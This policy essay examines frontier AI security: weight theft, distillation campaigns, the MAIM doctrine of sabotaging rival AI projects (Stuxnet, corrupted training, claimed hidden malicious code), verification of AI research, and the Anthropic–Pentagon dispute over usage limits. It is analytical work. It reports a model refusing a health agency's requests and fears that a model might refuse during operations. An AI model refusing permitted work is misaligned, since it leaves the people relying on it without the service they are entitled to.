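There seems to be no public audit that grades a leading developer against RAND's levels. Many companies hold commercial security certificates, but these mainly confirm that a company manages its security methodically, not that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Breaches are a better reason for outside checks than this lack of evidence. According to The Cipher Brief, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed design details, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

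Developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, but they could let government testers attack their systems and publish only the security level reached. Customers and foreign governments would then know how hard the weights are to steal, without seeing details that could help a thief.

### Four ways to enforce security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares four arrangements for improving developers' security. It draws on interviews and on seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

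| Arrangement | How it would work | Security expected | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | Congress sets up a regulator that can inspect, attack systems as a test, impose penalties and suspend operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet security standards to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies agree on standards, and outside assessors check them | Medium-low | Low |
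| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own safeguards and share information with agencies | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measured results. They depend largely on whether companies can refuse to take part. Only mandatory standards would cover every developer of high-risk models, and they offer the best chance of enforcing defences against foreign states. A developer could give up its government contracts if the standards for federal sales were too strict. An industry body has a reason to keep its standards low enough for companies to join.

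Mitch and colleagues don't favor one approach, because the choice depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become. The case for mandatory standards seems strong for the few developers whose models a foreign government might value in the billions. The loss from a theft would fall mostly on people outside the company, and companies spend too little on security when others bear the loss. The European Union already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity, but resisting state hackers would require a more precise standard.

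Authorisation for federal use could start sooner, since it relies on White House guidance and purchasing rules instead of a new law. It would also give the government experience in assessing developers before Congress decides whether to make the standards compulsory.

### Distillation

Even a developer with perfectly secure weights has to let customers use its model, which leaves the model open to distillation. In distillation, a competitor sends the model thousands or millions of questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

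Distilling a model can take little data. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and described a 2024 experiment in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

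Distillation is less serious than stealing the weights in that it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and the competitor still needs computing power. But its effects are just as hard to reverse, because closing the competitor's accounts doesn't remove what its model has learned. Chris Meserole, who leads the Frontier Model Forum, warned Congress that distillation passes on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Meserole (2026) pointed out in *The AI Security Landscape* that if the competitor then publishes its own weights, criminals can use those capabilities too.

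### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That month OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee.

The American government supported them in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused the same three companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies said the companies got around bans on Chinese users through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where requests come from. They considered it likely that the Chinese government knew, which is a weaker charge than that it gave the orders.

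Two details in the advisory are puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have been referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so using its answers may not have broken any rules. These details make the main accusation easier to dispute, but they don't disprove it.

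The accused companies have given few detailed answers. DeepSeek's researchers addressed earlier suspicions in September 2025, stating in material accompanying a *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's outputs, but conceding that the web pages used in its training probably contained some AI-generated text. Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about its researchers' published work on distillation.

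When American officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. The official also said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, including better engineering and data.

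### Punishing a breach of terms

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, and a customer who does so anyway breaks a contract. The developer can close the account or sue, but would struggle to collect damages in China. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is not itself illegal, as Reuters notes, and developers outside China also use it. Using fake identities or stolen passwords might support a fraud or hacking charge, but a paying customer who asks ordinary questions has probably committed no crime.

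The United States can punish a foreign company without proving a crime. If officials believe the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests, the Commerce Department can put it on the Entity List, which bars it from buying American technology without a licence. This is a severe penalty for an AI developer that needs advanced chips. The United States therefore has the capability to punish distillation, but its resolve is much less certain.

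*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved the listings but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. According to *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026), DeepSeek was to be listed for allegedly supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations. Even this more serious accusation did not lead to punishment at the time.

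In November the administration took tougher action, but on chips. It told data centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to obtain licences before exporting advanced chips, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. A week later it added seven companies to the Entity List. Eastland and Diaz reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that one was a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips. The government's stated concern was that the companies might pass chips to unauthorised users, not that they had distilled American models.

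These measures may even weaken a threat meant to deter distillation. If the United States restricts Chinese developers' access to chips whether or not they copy models, they have less to lose by continuing to copy. Harsher measures would also further strain relations with Beijing. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already counted the new chip curbs among the tests of the truce between the two countries.

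The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise developers to make distillation harder by looking for suspicious accounts, comparing what they find with other companies and subtly altering the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altered answers would spoil the copier's training data, but they could also mislead an innocent customer who doesn't know they are under suspicion. When the evidence is weak, slowing or closing the account is safer because the customer can see what has happened and appeal.

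The three agencies call distillation legitimate and useful, so any threat of punishment should be narrower than a general warning against it. The government could reserve penalties for companies that use false identities, stolen accounts or disguised resellers to evade a ban. Chinese developers might understand this distinction, since some have already asked their own regulator what counts as ordinary use of foreign models. It would also give Chinese officials something specific to enforce if they meant what they said in Chengdu.

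Deterring distillation should be easier than deterring the theft of weights, because developers can see it happening and can often identify the company that benefits. But q in the worked example is the chance that the company is punished, which takes more than identifying it. The United States has named six companies and, by late November, had not publicly penalised any of them for distillation. Until it does, they have little reason to expect that being named will harm them.

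## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project when companies run it

Sanctions over distillation would punish a company for copying an existing model, but a state that fears what a rival is about to build may prefer to stop the rival from finishing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that the leading powers will threaten to sabotage one another's most ambitious AI projects, and argues that these threats could help keep the peace. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

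### A ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might invent weapons that left its rivals defenceless. It might also lose control of the system, which could be just as bad for those rivals. Either prospect gives them a reason to sabotage the project early. The measures they could take escalate from spying to covert interference with training, then open cyberattacks, and finally strikes on data centres. A state that expects such measures has less to gain from racing ahead.

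Threatening sabotage is mostly deterrence by denial, in which the rival state holds back because it expects its project to fail. Unlike nuclear retaliation, the sabotage comes before the dangerous act. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

For MAIM to work, a state has to see the rival's project, judge that it has crossed a line, threaten someone who can stop the project, be able to sabotage it, and avoid starting a war. The theory is mainly about governments, but American companies choose what to train and where. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker but admits that independent companies make many of the key decisions.

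### Watching a company from abroad

Armies reveal some of their intentions when they move troops or raise their alert level, but a spy watching an AI developer sees chip orders, building permits and staff who won't discuss their work, all of which have ordinary commercial explanations. A developer that moves its weights to an isolated network, as RAND recommends for the most valuable models, may appear to a foreign analyst to be hiding a breakthrough. Its executives may also exaggerate their progress to attract investors. Hendrycks and Khoja cite remarks by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that companies plan to automate AI research, and a rival's analysts will read the same remarks.

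Jason Ross Arnold examined these difficulties in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm can matter more. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold also counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some working at several sites, so a foreign intelligence service has to watch many organisations.

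Even a small error rate can make most alarms false when a foreign service watches many innocent projects. Suppose it monitors 20 projects, only one of which is a bid for dominance. It recognises that one 80% of the time and wrongly suspects each of the others 10% of the time. On average it will raise 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms will be right. For 90% to be right, it would have to wrongly suspect each innocent project less than 0.5% of the time.

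Spying also creates suspicion, as it does in power grids, because a developer that finds an intruder can't tell whether the intruder came to measure progress, copy the model or corrupt the training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM didn't create it. They are right that states would spy and guess without MAIM. But a doctrine that encourages states to act on their guesses makes wrong guesses more harmful, so it needs better evidence than ordinary espionage does.

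### Where the line would be

The clearest line Hendrycks proposes is "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. He expects this to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and interfere.

David Abecassis doubts this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to prevent the development of AI smarter than people. Abecassis notes that some researchers think recursion could be too fast to interrupt. A developer could also approach it gradually, handing over a little more of its research each month, so that a rival never has an obvious moment to act. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the early stages may already be visible in the crucial role that AI coding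 agents play in building AI. A coding model that a company trains for its customers may also be better at AI research, even if nobody planned that.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, deterrence can work without a precise line. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. The example only partly supports their claim, because every government knows that blacking out a country is hostile, while training a better model is normal business. A company can't avoid a forbidden activity that it can't distinguish from its ordinary work.

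MIRI would set the limit earlier, at chip production or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI needs. Inspectors could count chips more easily than judge research, and a company would know in advance whether it was allowed to build a data centre. The drawback would be much larger, since such a limit would also hold back harmless and useful AI.

### Whom the threat addresses

A threat works only if its recipient hears it, believes it and can comply. A government that runs the project itself can do all three. If a company runs it, the threat may reach only people who don't control the training.

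A rival would probably address its threat to Washington. When Chinese officials in Geneva hinted at a connection between the Volt Typhoon intrusions and Taiwan, they were speaking to American officials, not to the utilities whose networks the hackers had entered. If officials kept such a warning secret or dismissed it as a bluff, the AI developer would go on training, and the rival might take that for defiance.

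Even a government that takes the threat seriously may not be able to comply. President Trump's June 2026 order gives the US government no power to stop a training run. A president could try to use emergency powers, but the developer could challenge this in court while the rival waited for a result. MIRI adds that a government may not want to intervene, for fear of losing whatever chance its companies have of winning.

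The rival could instead threaten the company directly. Executives might well care about losing a data centre, but a developer that slows down alone loses customers to American competitors that nobody has threatened. If the developers agreed to slow down together, they could face an antitrust case. The rival would therefore have to threaten all of them, or the government would have to impose the same limit on each.

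Foreign governments may ignore these distinctions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at Go as a sign of American state power. The Defense Department's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, strengthen that impression. A rival that sees developers as part of the state will interpret a company's refusal to stop as the government's decision.

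The problem is smaller when the United States threatens China. Arnold notes that Chinese developers must assist their government whenever it asks, so Beijing could probably stop the work if threatened. MAIM may therefore be less mutual than its name suggests, because Washington has less control over American AI projects than Beijing has over Chinese ones.

Companies' operations in allied countries further complicate such threats. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and American developers use data centres in Europe and the Gulf. A company told to stop a training run in Texas might continue it in a country that had received no threat. If the rival sabotaged that site, it would be attacking a country whose government may have had no say in the project.

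### What Stuxnet delayed

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, is the longest-studied case of sabotage against a strategic technology programme. The plant was not connected to the internet. Security researchers traced the malware's early spread to five Iranian companies, most likely targeted because their engineers could carry it into the plant on laptops or memory sticks. Inside the plant, it searched for the Siemens equipment that controlled the centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning very fast. It sped up the rotors for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, then slowed them almost to a halt for 50 minutes, while hiding its changes from the plant's engineers.

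MIRI estimates that Stuxnet damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines within months. Estimates of the delay vary widely. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's internal estimates were between 18 months and two years, but that some experts inside and outside government were sceptical. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that follows Iran's programme, concluded in 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but that Iran's stock of enriched uranium had kept growing.

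Whether such a delay would be enough in AI depends on how far ahead the target is. Suppose the leading developer is eight months ahead and sabotage delays it by three months. It would still be five months ahead and would have a reason to improve its security. An 18-month delay would remove the lead, but only if it affected every company ahead of the saboteur. Iran had one main enrichment plant at the time, while an American developer has close competitors that would keep working.

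Restarting training is also easier than replacing a centrifuge. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so after an attack they can go back to the last good copy. Subtle corruption would do more harm, because they might not know which copies to trust. In the war games that Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he had not seen sabotage halt development, even when it was unrestricted. War games depend on their designers' assumptions, so they only weakly support his view.

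Stuxnet worked partly because the Iranians didn't know about it and could blame faulty parts. An AI developer could also mistake sabotage for ordinary faults, because large training runs often break down. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training one of its Llama 3 models, or about one every three hours. But if the company mistook sabotage for one of these faults, it would repair the equipment and continue without realising that anyone had warned it.

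Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. That is true only if the victim knows it was sabotage. Somebody also has to tell the government, and a developer may be slow to report a failed training run because the news could alarm its investors.

### Why a secret capability makes a poor threat

A saboteur could solve this problem by announcing what it can do, but it might then lose the ability to do it. Stuxnet took years to build and relied on four previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Windows. In June 2010 a small security company in Belarus found the malware on a customer's computer. Companies that had no quarrel with the United States or Israel then made it ineffective. Microsoft fixed the flaws over the following months, Siemens published a removal tool, and security companies updated their products to detect the malware.

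If a state told an AI developer how it planned to corrupt a model's training, the developer's engineers would know what to fix. If the state gave no details, the developer might not believe the threat. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied similar choices in the Cold War in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). They argue that a state is more willing to reveal a secret capability if it has others to replace it and the adversary will find it hard to counter.

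A state can also hint that it is able to carry out sabotage. In June 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had placed malware in Russia's power grid, and that American officials had raised no security objections to the story. The newspaper suggested that they may have wanted Russia to notice. Russian engineers learned from the story that they had a problem, but not where to look. Hints work better as a general warning than for MAIM, which requires the company to connect the threat with a particular project and believe that the saboteur can reach it.

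Delaney mentions that China could use even fewer resources by claiming to have hidden malicious code in an American model, whether or not it had. The developer might be unable to prove that the model was clean, so the armed forces might not trust it with sensitive work, and commercial customers might leave. But if a state made false claims too often, people would soon stop believing its true claims as well.

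Some vulnerabilities remain after everyone knows about them. Hendrycks and Khoja point to huge data centres that companies can't easily bury, and to chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, which is realistic for threats against such targets. But these threats are more provocative than using a hidden flaw in a company's software, which is the quietest form of sabotage and the first option a state loses by discussing it openly.

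### Sabotage without war

Private ownership may make the lower rungs of the escalation ladder safer for the saboteur. Governments have rarely treated cyberattacks on companies as armed attacks, so a state that covertly sabotaged a training run could reasonably expect sanctions at worst. But an AI developer whose models the armed forces use might get stronger backing than a film studio did. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case the threat of retaliation would deter it from sabotage.

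Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will change as governments understand the stakes, and that states may come to see a bid for dominance as an act of war in itself. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over seemingly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival, and they think it unclear whether cyberattacks would work. But they believe a state might risk war if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

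In his review, Delaney estimated the chances of three events, each depending on the ones before:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
| All three happen | about 25% |

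These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the last step assumes that companies stop when the US government gives way. If it stopped them only four times in five, the overall figure would fall to 20%.

MAIM also conflicts with the effort to protect model weights. Cyber sabotage requires networks that a rival can break into. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose raising security to RAND's highest level, so that rivals can see the work and disrupt it without missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if AI projects could resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

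That is a drawback of good security, but weak security seems worse. A developer can't leave its network open to Chinese saboteurs while closing it to thieves. A supporter of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counted theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft might calm the rival, but it would also give more people access to the model. If governments want to stay able to disrupt each other's projects, it would be safer to target electricity and cooling than to rely on access to the weights.

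### The alternatives of 2026

Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised MAIM soon after it appeared, and two of them have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so that no single moment would justify an attack. He wants both countries to promise not to sabotage each other's progress and to protect their AI systems well enough that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, similarly favour making AI systems more resilient over slowing their development.

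Companies would have to do most of this work, such as spreading training over several sites and keeping spare transformers. As with other defences, the government would probably have to pay for some of it or require it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that American deterrence plans include the companies that hold the important assets. It also recommends making the limits public but keeping the possible responses secret, and warns that public messages can reveal vulnerabilities as well as resolve.

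Promises of restraint are harder to make believable. Patell and Guest explain that a government may sincerely promise not to use AI to destroy its rivals, but a later government with overwhelming power might break the promise with few consequences. They still think partial reassurance could be enough, since a rival will be unsure whether such power is possible. Companies could help. One measure Patell and Guest consider is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. A rival would want proof that the model followed the document and that nobody could remove the rule later.

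### Inspecting a private project

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, and eventually off-switches that several governments control. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat is supposed to bring about inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with spying and add verification later.

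International inspectors already visit commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, though American law requires the owner's consent or a warrant. The American chemical industry supported the treaty and helped work out inspection rules that protected trade secrets. But in 2001 the United States rejected a similar system for biological weapons, partly because it might expose companies' confidential information. AI developers would have at least as much to lose as these companies if an inspector copied their weights.

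Some checks reveal much less than others:

| Check | What it could establish | What it would miss | Risk to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Whether declared chips are where the company says | What the chips are doing | Low |
| Electricity use | Roughly how hard a site is working | Whether it is training a model or serving customers | Low |
| Training records | Whether a declared training run matches the computing used | Work on undeclared chips | Moderate |
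| Research staff and code | Whether people still direct the research | Work hidden elsewhere | High |

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check training records. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model's weights, and the company would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would repeat a small part of the training to see whether the recorded steps lead from one fingerprint to the next.

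Neither check would detect intelligence recursion, the line that Hendrycks most wants to enforce, because recursion depends on who or what is directing the research, and the company knows that best. Some developers' safety frameworks already treat automated AI research as a reason for extra safeguards, so a government could require those developers to report when they reach that threshold and to let an independent examiner question their staff. A foreign government would have to trust the examiner, which would be easier if both countries had helped choose one.

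A shared off-switch would require much more of companies. A commercial data centre may serve hospitals and banks while it trains a model, and a foreign government's decision to stop the training could interrupt those services too. Hackers would also have a strong reason to attack the switch. Companies would need separate facilities for the training covered by the agreement, a contract specifying who would pay for a mistaken shutdown, and a law requiring all their domestic competitors to accept the same terms.

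## When the state must borrow its offensive AI from companies

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project or wipe a gang's servers needs tools it can rely on. In cyber conflict, companies mostly owned the targets, while governments kept their own offensive tools. Intelligence agencies hired contractors and bought software flaws from private dealers, but once they had working malware, no supplier could easily take it back. With frontier AI, companies own a leading offensive capability as well as many of the targets, and a government that wants to use that capability has to ask them for access.

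### Models that can attack a network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated corporate network for models to attack. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the full attack soon afterwards.

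The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so these results don't show that the models could break into a well-defended bank. Intelligence agencies also have informers, intercepted messages and long-standing access to target networks, which no model can supply. But a model that does 20 hours of expert work would be valuable to any military hacking force, because skilled hackers are scarce. The institute could measure this ability only because the developers gave it access, so even a government needs their cooperation to estimate it.

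Both companies have restricted their most capable hacking models. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations the model for defensive work. In September OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber abilities.

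These restrictions let developers decide which officials to trust. A later version, Mythos 5.2, is now available to American public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, but only after they pass Anthropic's vetting, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Governments normally vet contractors before sharing secrets with them.

### What borrowing does to a threat

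An adversary weighing a threat has to judge the government's capability and resolve. If the government borrows the capability from a company, the adversary also has to judge the company's willingness to help. Much of the evidence for that is public, including the company's usage policy, its executives' essays and its lawsuits.

In the earlier worked example, deterring the attacker took a penalty of about $147 million when the company chose its own defences. If the government can impose that penalty only with a borrowed model, and the attacker thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the developer will refuse, the penalty has to be about $183 million to have the same effect. Adding a second, equally good developer that decides independently would lower the figure to about $153 million, because both would refuse only one time in 25. The second developer doesn't help if both object to the same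 things.

Another risk is that developers keep replacing their models, and the next version may decline tasks the last one performed, or arrive late. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, partly to improve the protection of model weights. The delay may well be wise, but a military planner counting on the new model has to wait too.

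A developer can also sell the same capability to other customers, which a government would never do with its best malware. Some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the owners have repaired. Every repair protects somebody, but some may also close a route the NSA was using to watch a foreign government.

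Borrowing AI matters much less for most of the punishments governments have used, because sanctions, indictments and export bans don't require an AI model. Relying on companies weakens threats to hack, and it may eventually weaken persistent engagement if adversaries automate their operations and Cyber Command can't.

The Pentagon has responded by finding more suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks for lawful operational use. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI developer xAI. Only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX were training leading models of their own. The rest mainly provide cloud services, chips or open-weight models, so the eight are not substitutes for one another.

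The Pentagon was replacing Anthropic's model, Claude, because of a dispute that had begun a year earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying that about 90% of the classified work done with Anthropic's models had already moved to other suppliers. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever made it, because the leading developer changes so often.

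### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The rules they accepted allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

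Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, replied that the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

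At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a phase-out of up to six months. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

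Meanwhile the government kept talking to Anthropic. On 4 March, the day the company received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, news organisations reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos, though it was unclear what for. These reports, which foreign governments could also read, suggest that some officials considered the model too useful to give up.

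The two designations went to different courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also rejected the designation, because the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The Pentagon had suggested that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that once the military has a copy of the model, Anthropic cannot see the instructions, change the model or shut it down.

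On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The second law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But he thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to protect the government from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain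 Risk Designation*).

The judges also drew different conclusions from the same two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The appeals court counted both incidents in the government's favour because each could leave an officer unsure what Claude would do.

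Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. There was no public sign of a decision by the end of November, so the appeals court's ruling still stands and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contractors' defence work.

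The dispute is weaker evidence about cyber deterrence than it seems, because Anthropic had allowed offensive cyber operations all along and its two limits would not have stopped the United States from hacking an adversary's servers. It is more worrying for deterrence that a disagreement about other uses led the Pentagon to exclude the maker of one of the best hacking models.

### The companies' case for limits

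Manufacturers routinely tell buyers what their products can't safely do. An aircraft maker states the maximum load, and an air force that ignores it takes a foolish risk. Amodei similarly argued to the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail. An outside tester can find many of these failures too, but the developer has usually seen more.

The argument about surveillance is different because it concerns values as much as reliability. A company has a weaker case here, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Still, a business can ordinarily decline work it considers wrong, and Lin pointed out that the Pentagon can still choose another supplier. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch.

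MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argued that no company can promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Developers might respond by dropping useful safeguards or keeping their best models away from the military.

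In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared people could die if a model refused instructions during an operation.

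How much uncertainty a limit creates depends on its form. Officers can plan around a fixed rule known in advance, for example by using another model for the restricted task. It is much harder to plan around permission that a company may or may not give during an operation, and an adversary would benefit if the company could not be reached. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested a similar arrangement in December 2025, when its leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

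The Pentagon has been willing to sign contracts that mention limits. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in the wording it published in early 2026, OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and tied the limit on weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was criticising a competitor that had just won the work his company lost, but he was right that the government can weaken such a limit by changing the law or policy behind it.

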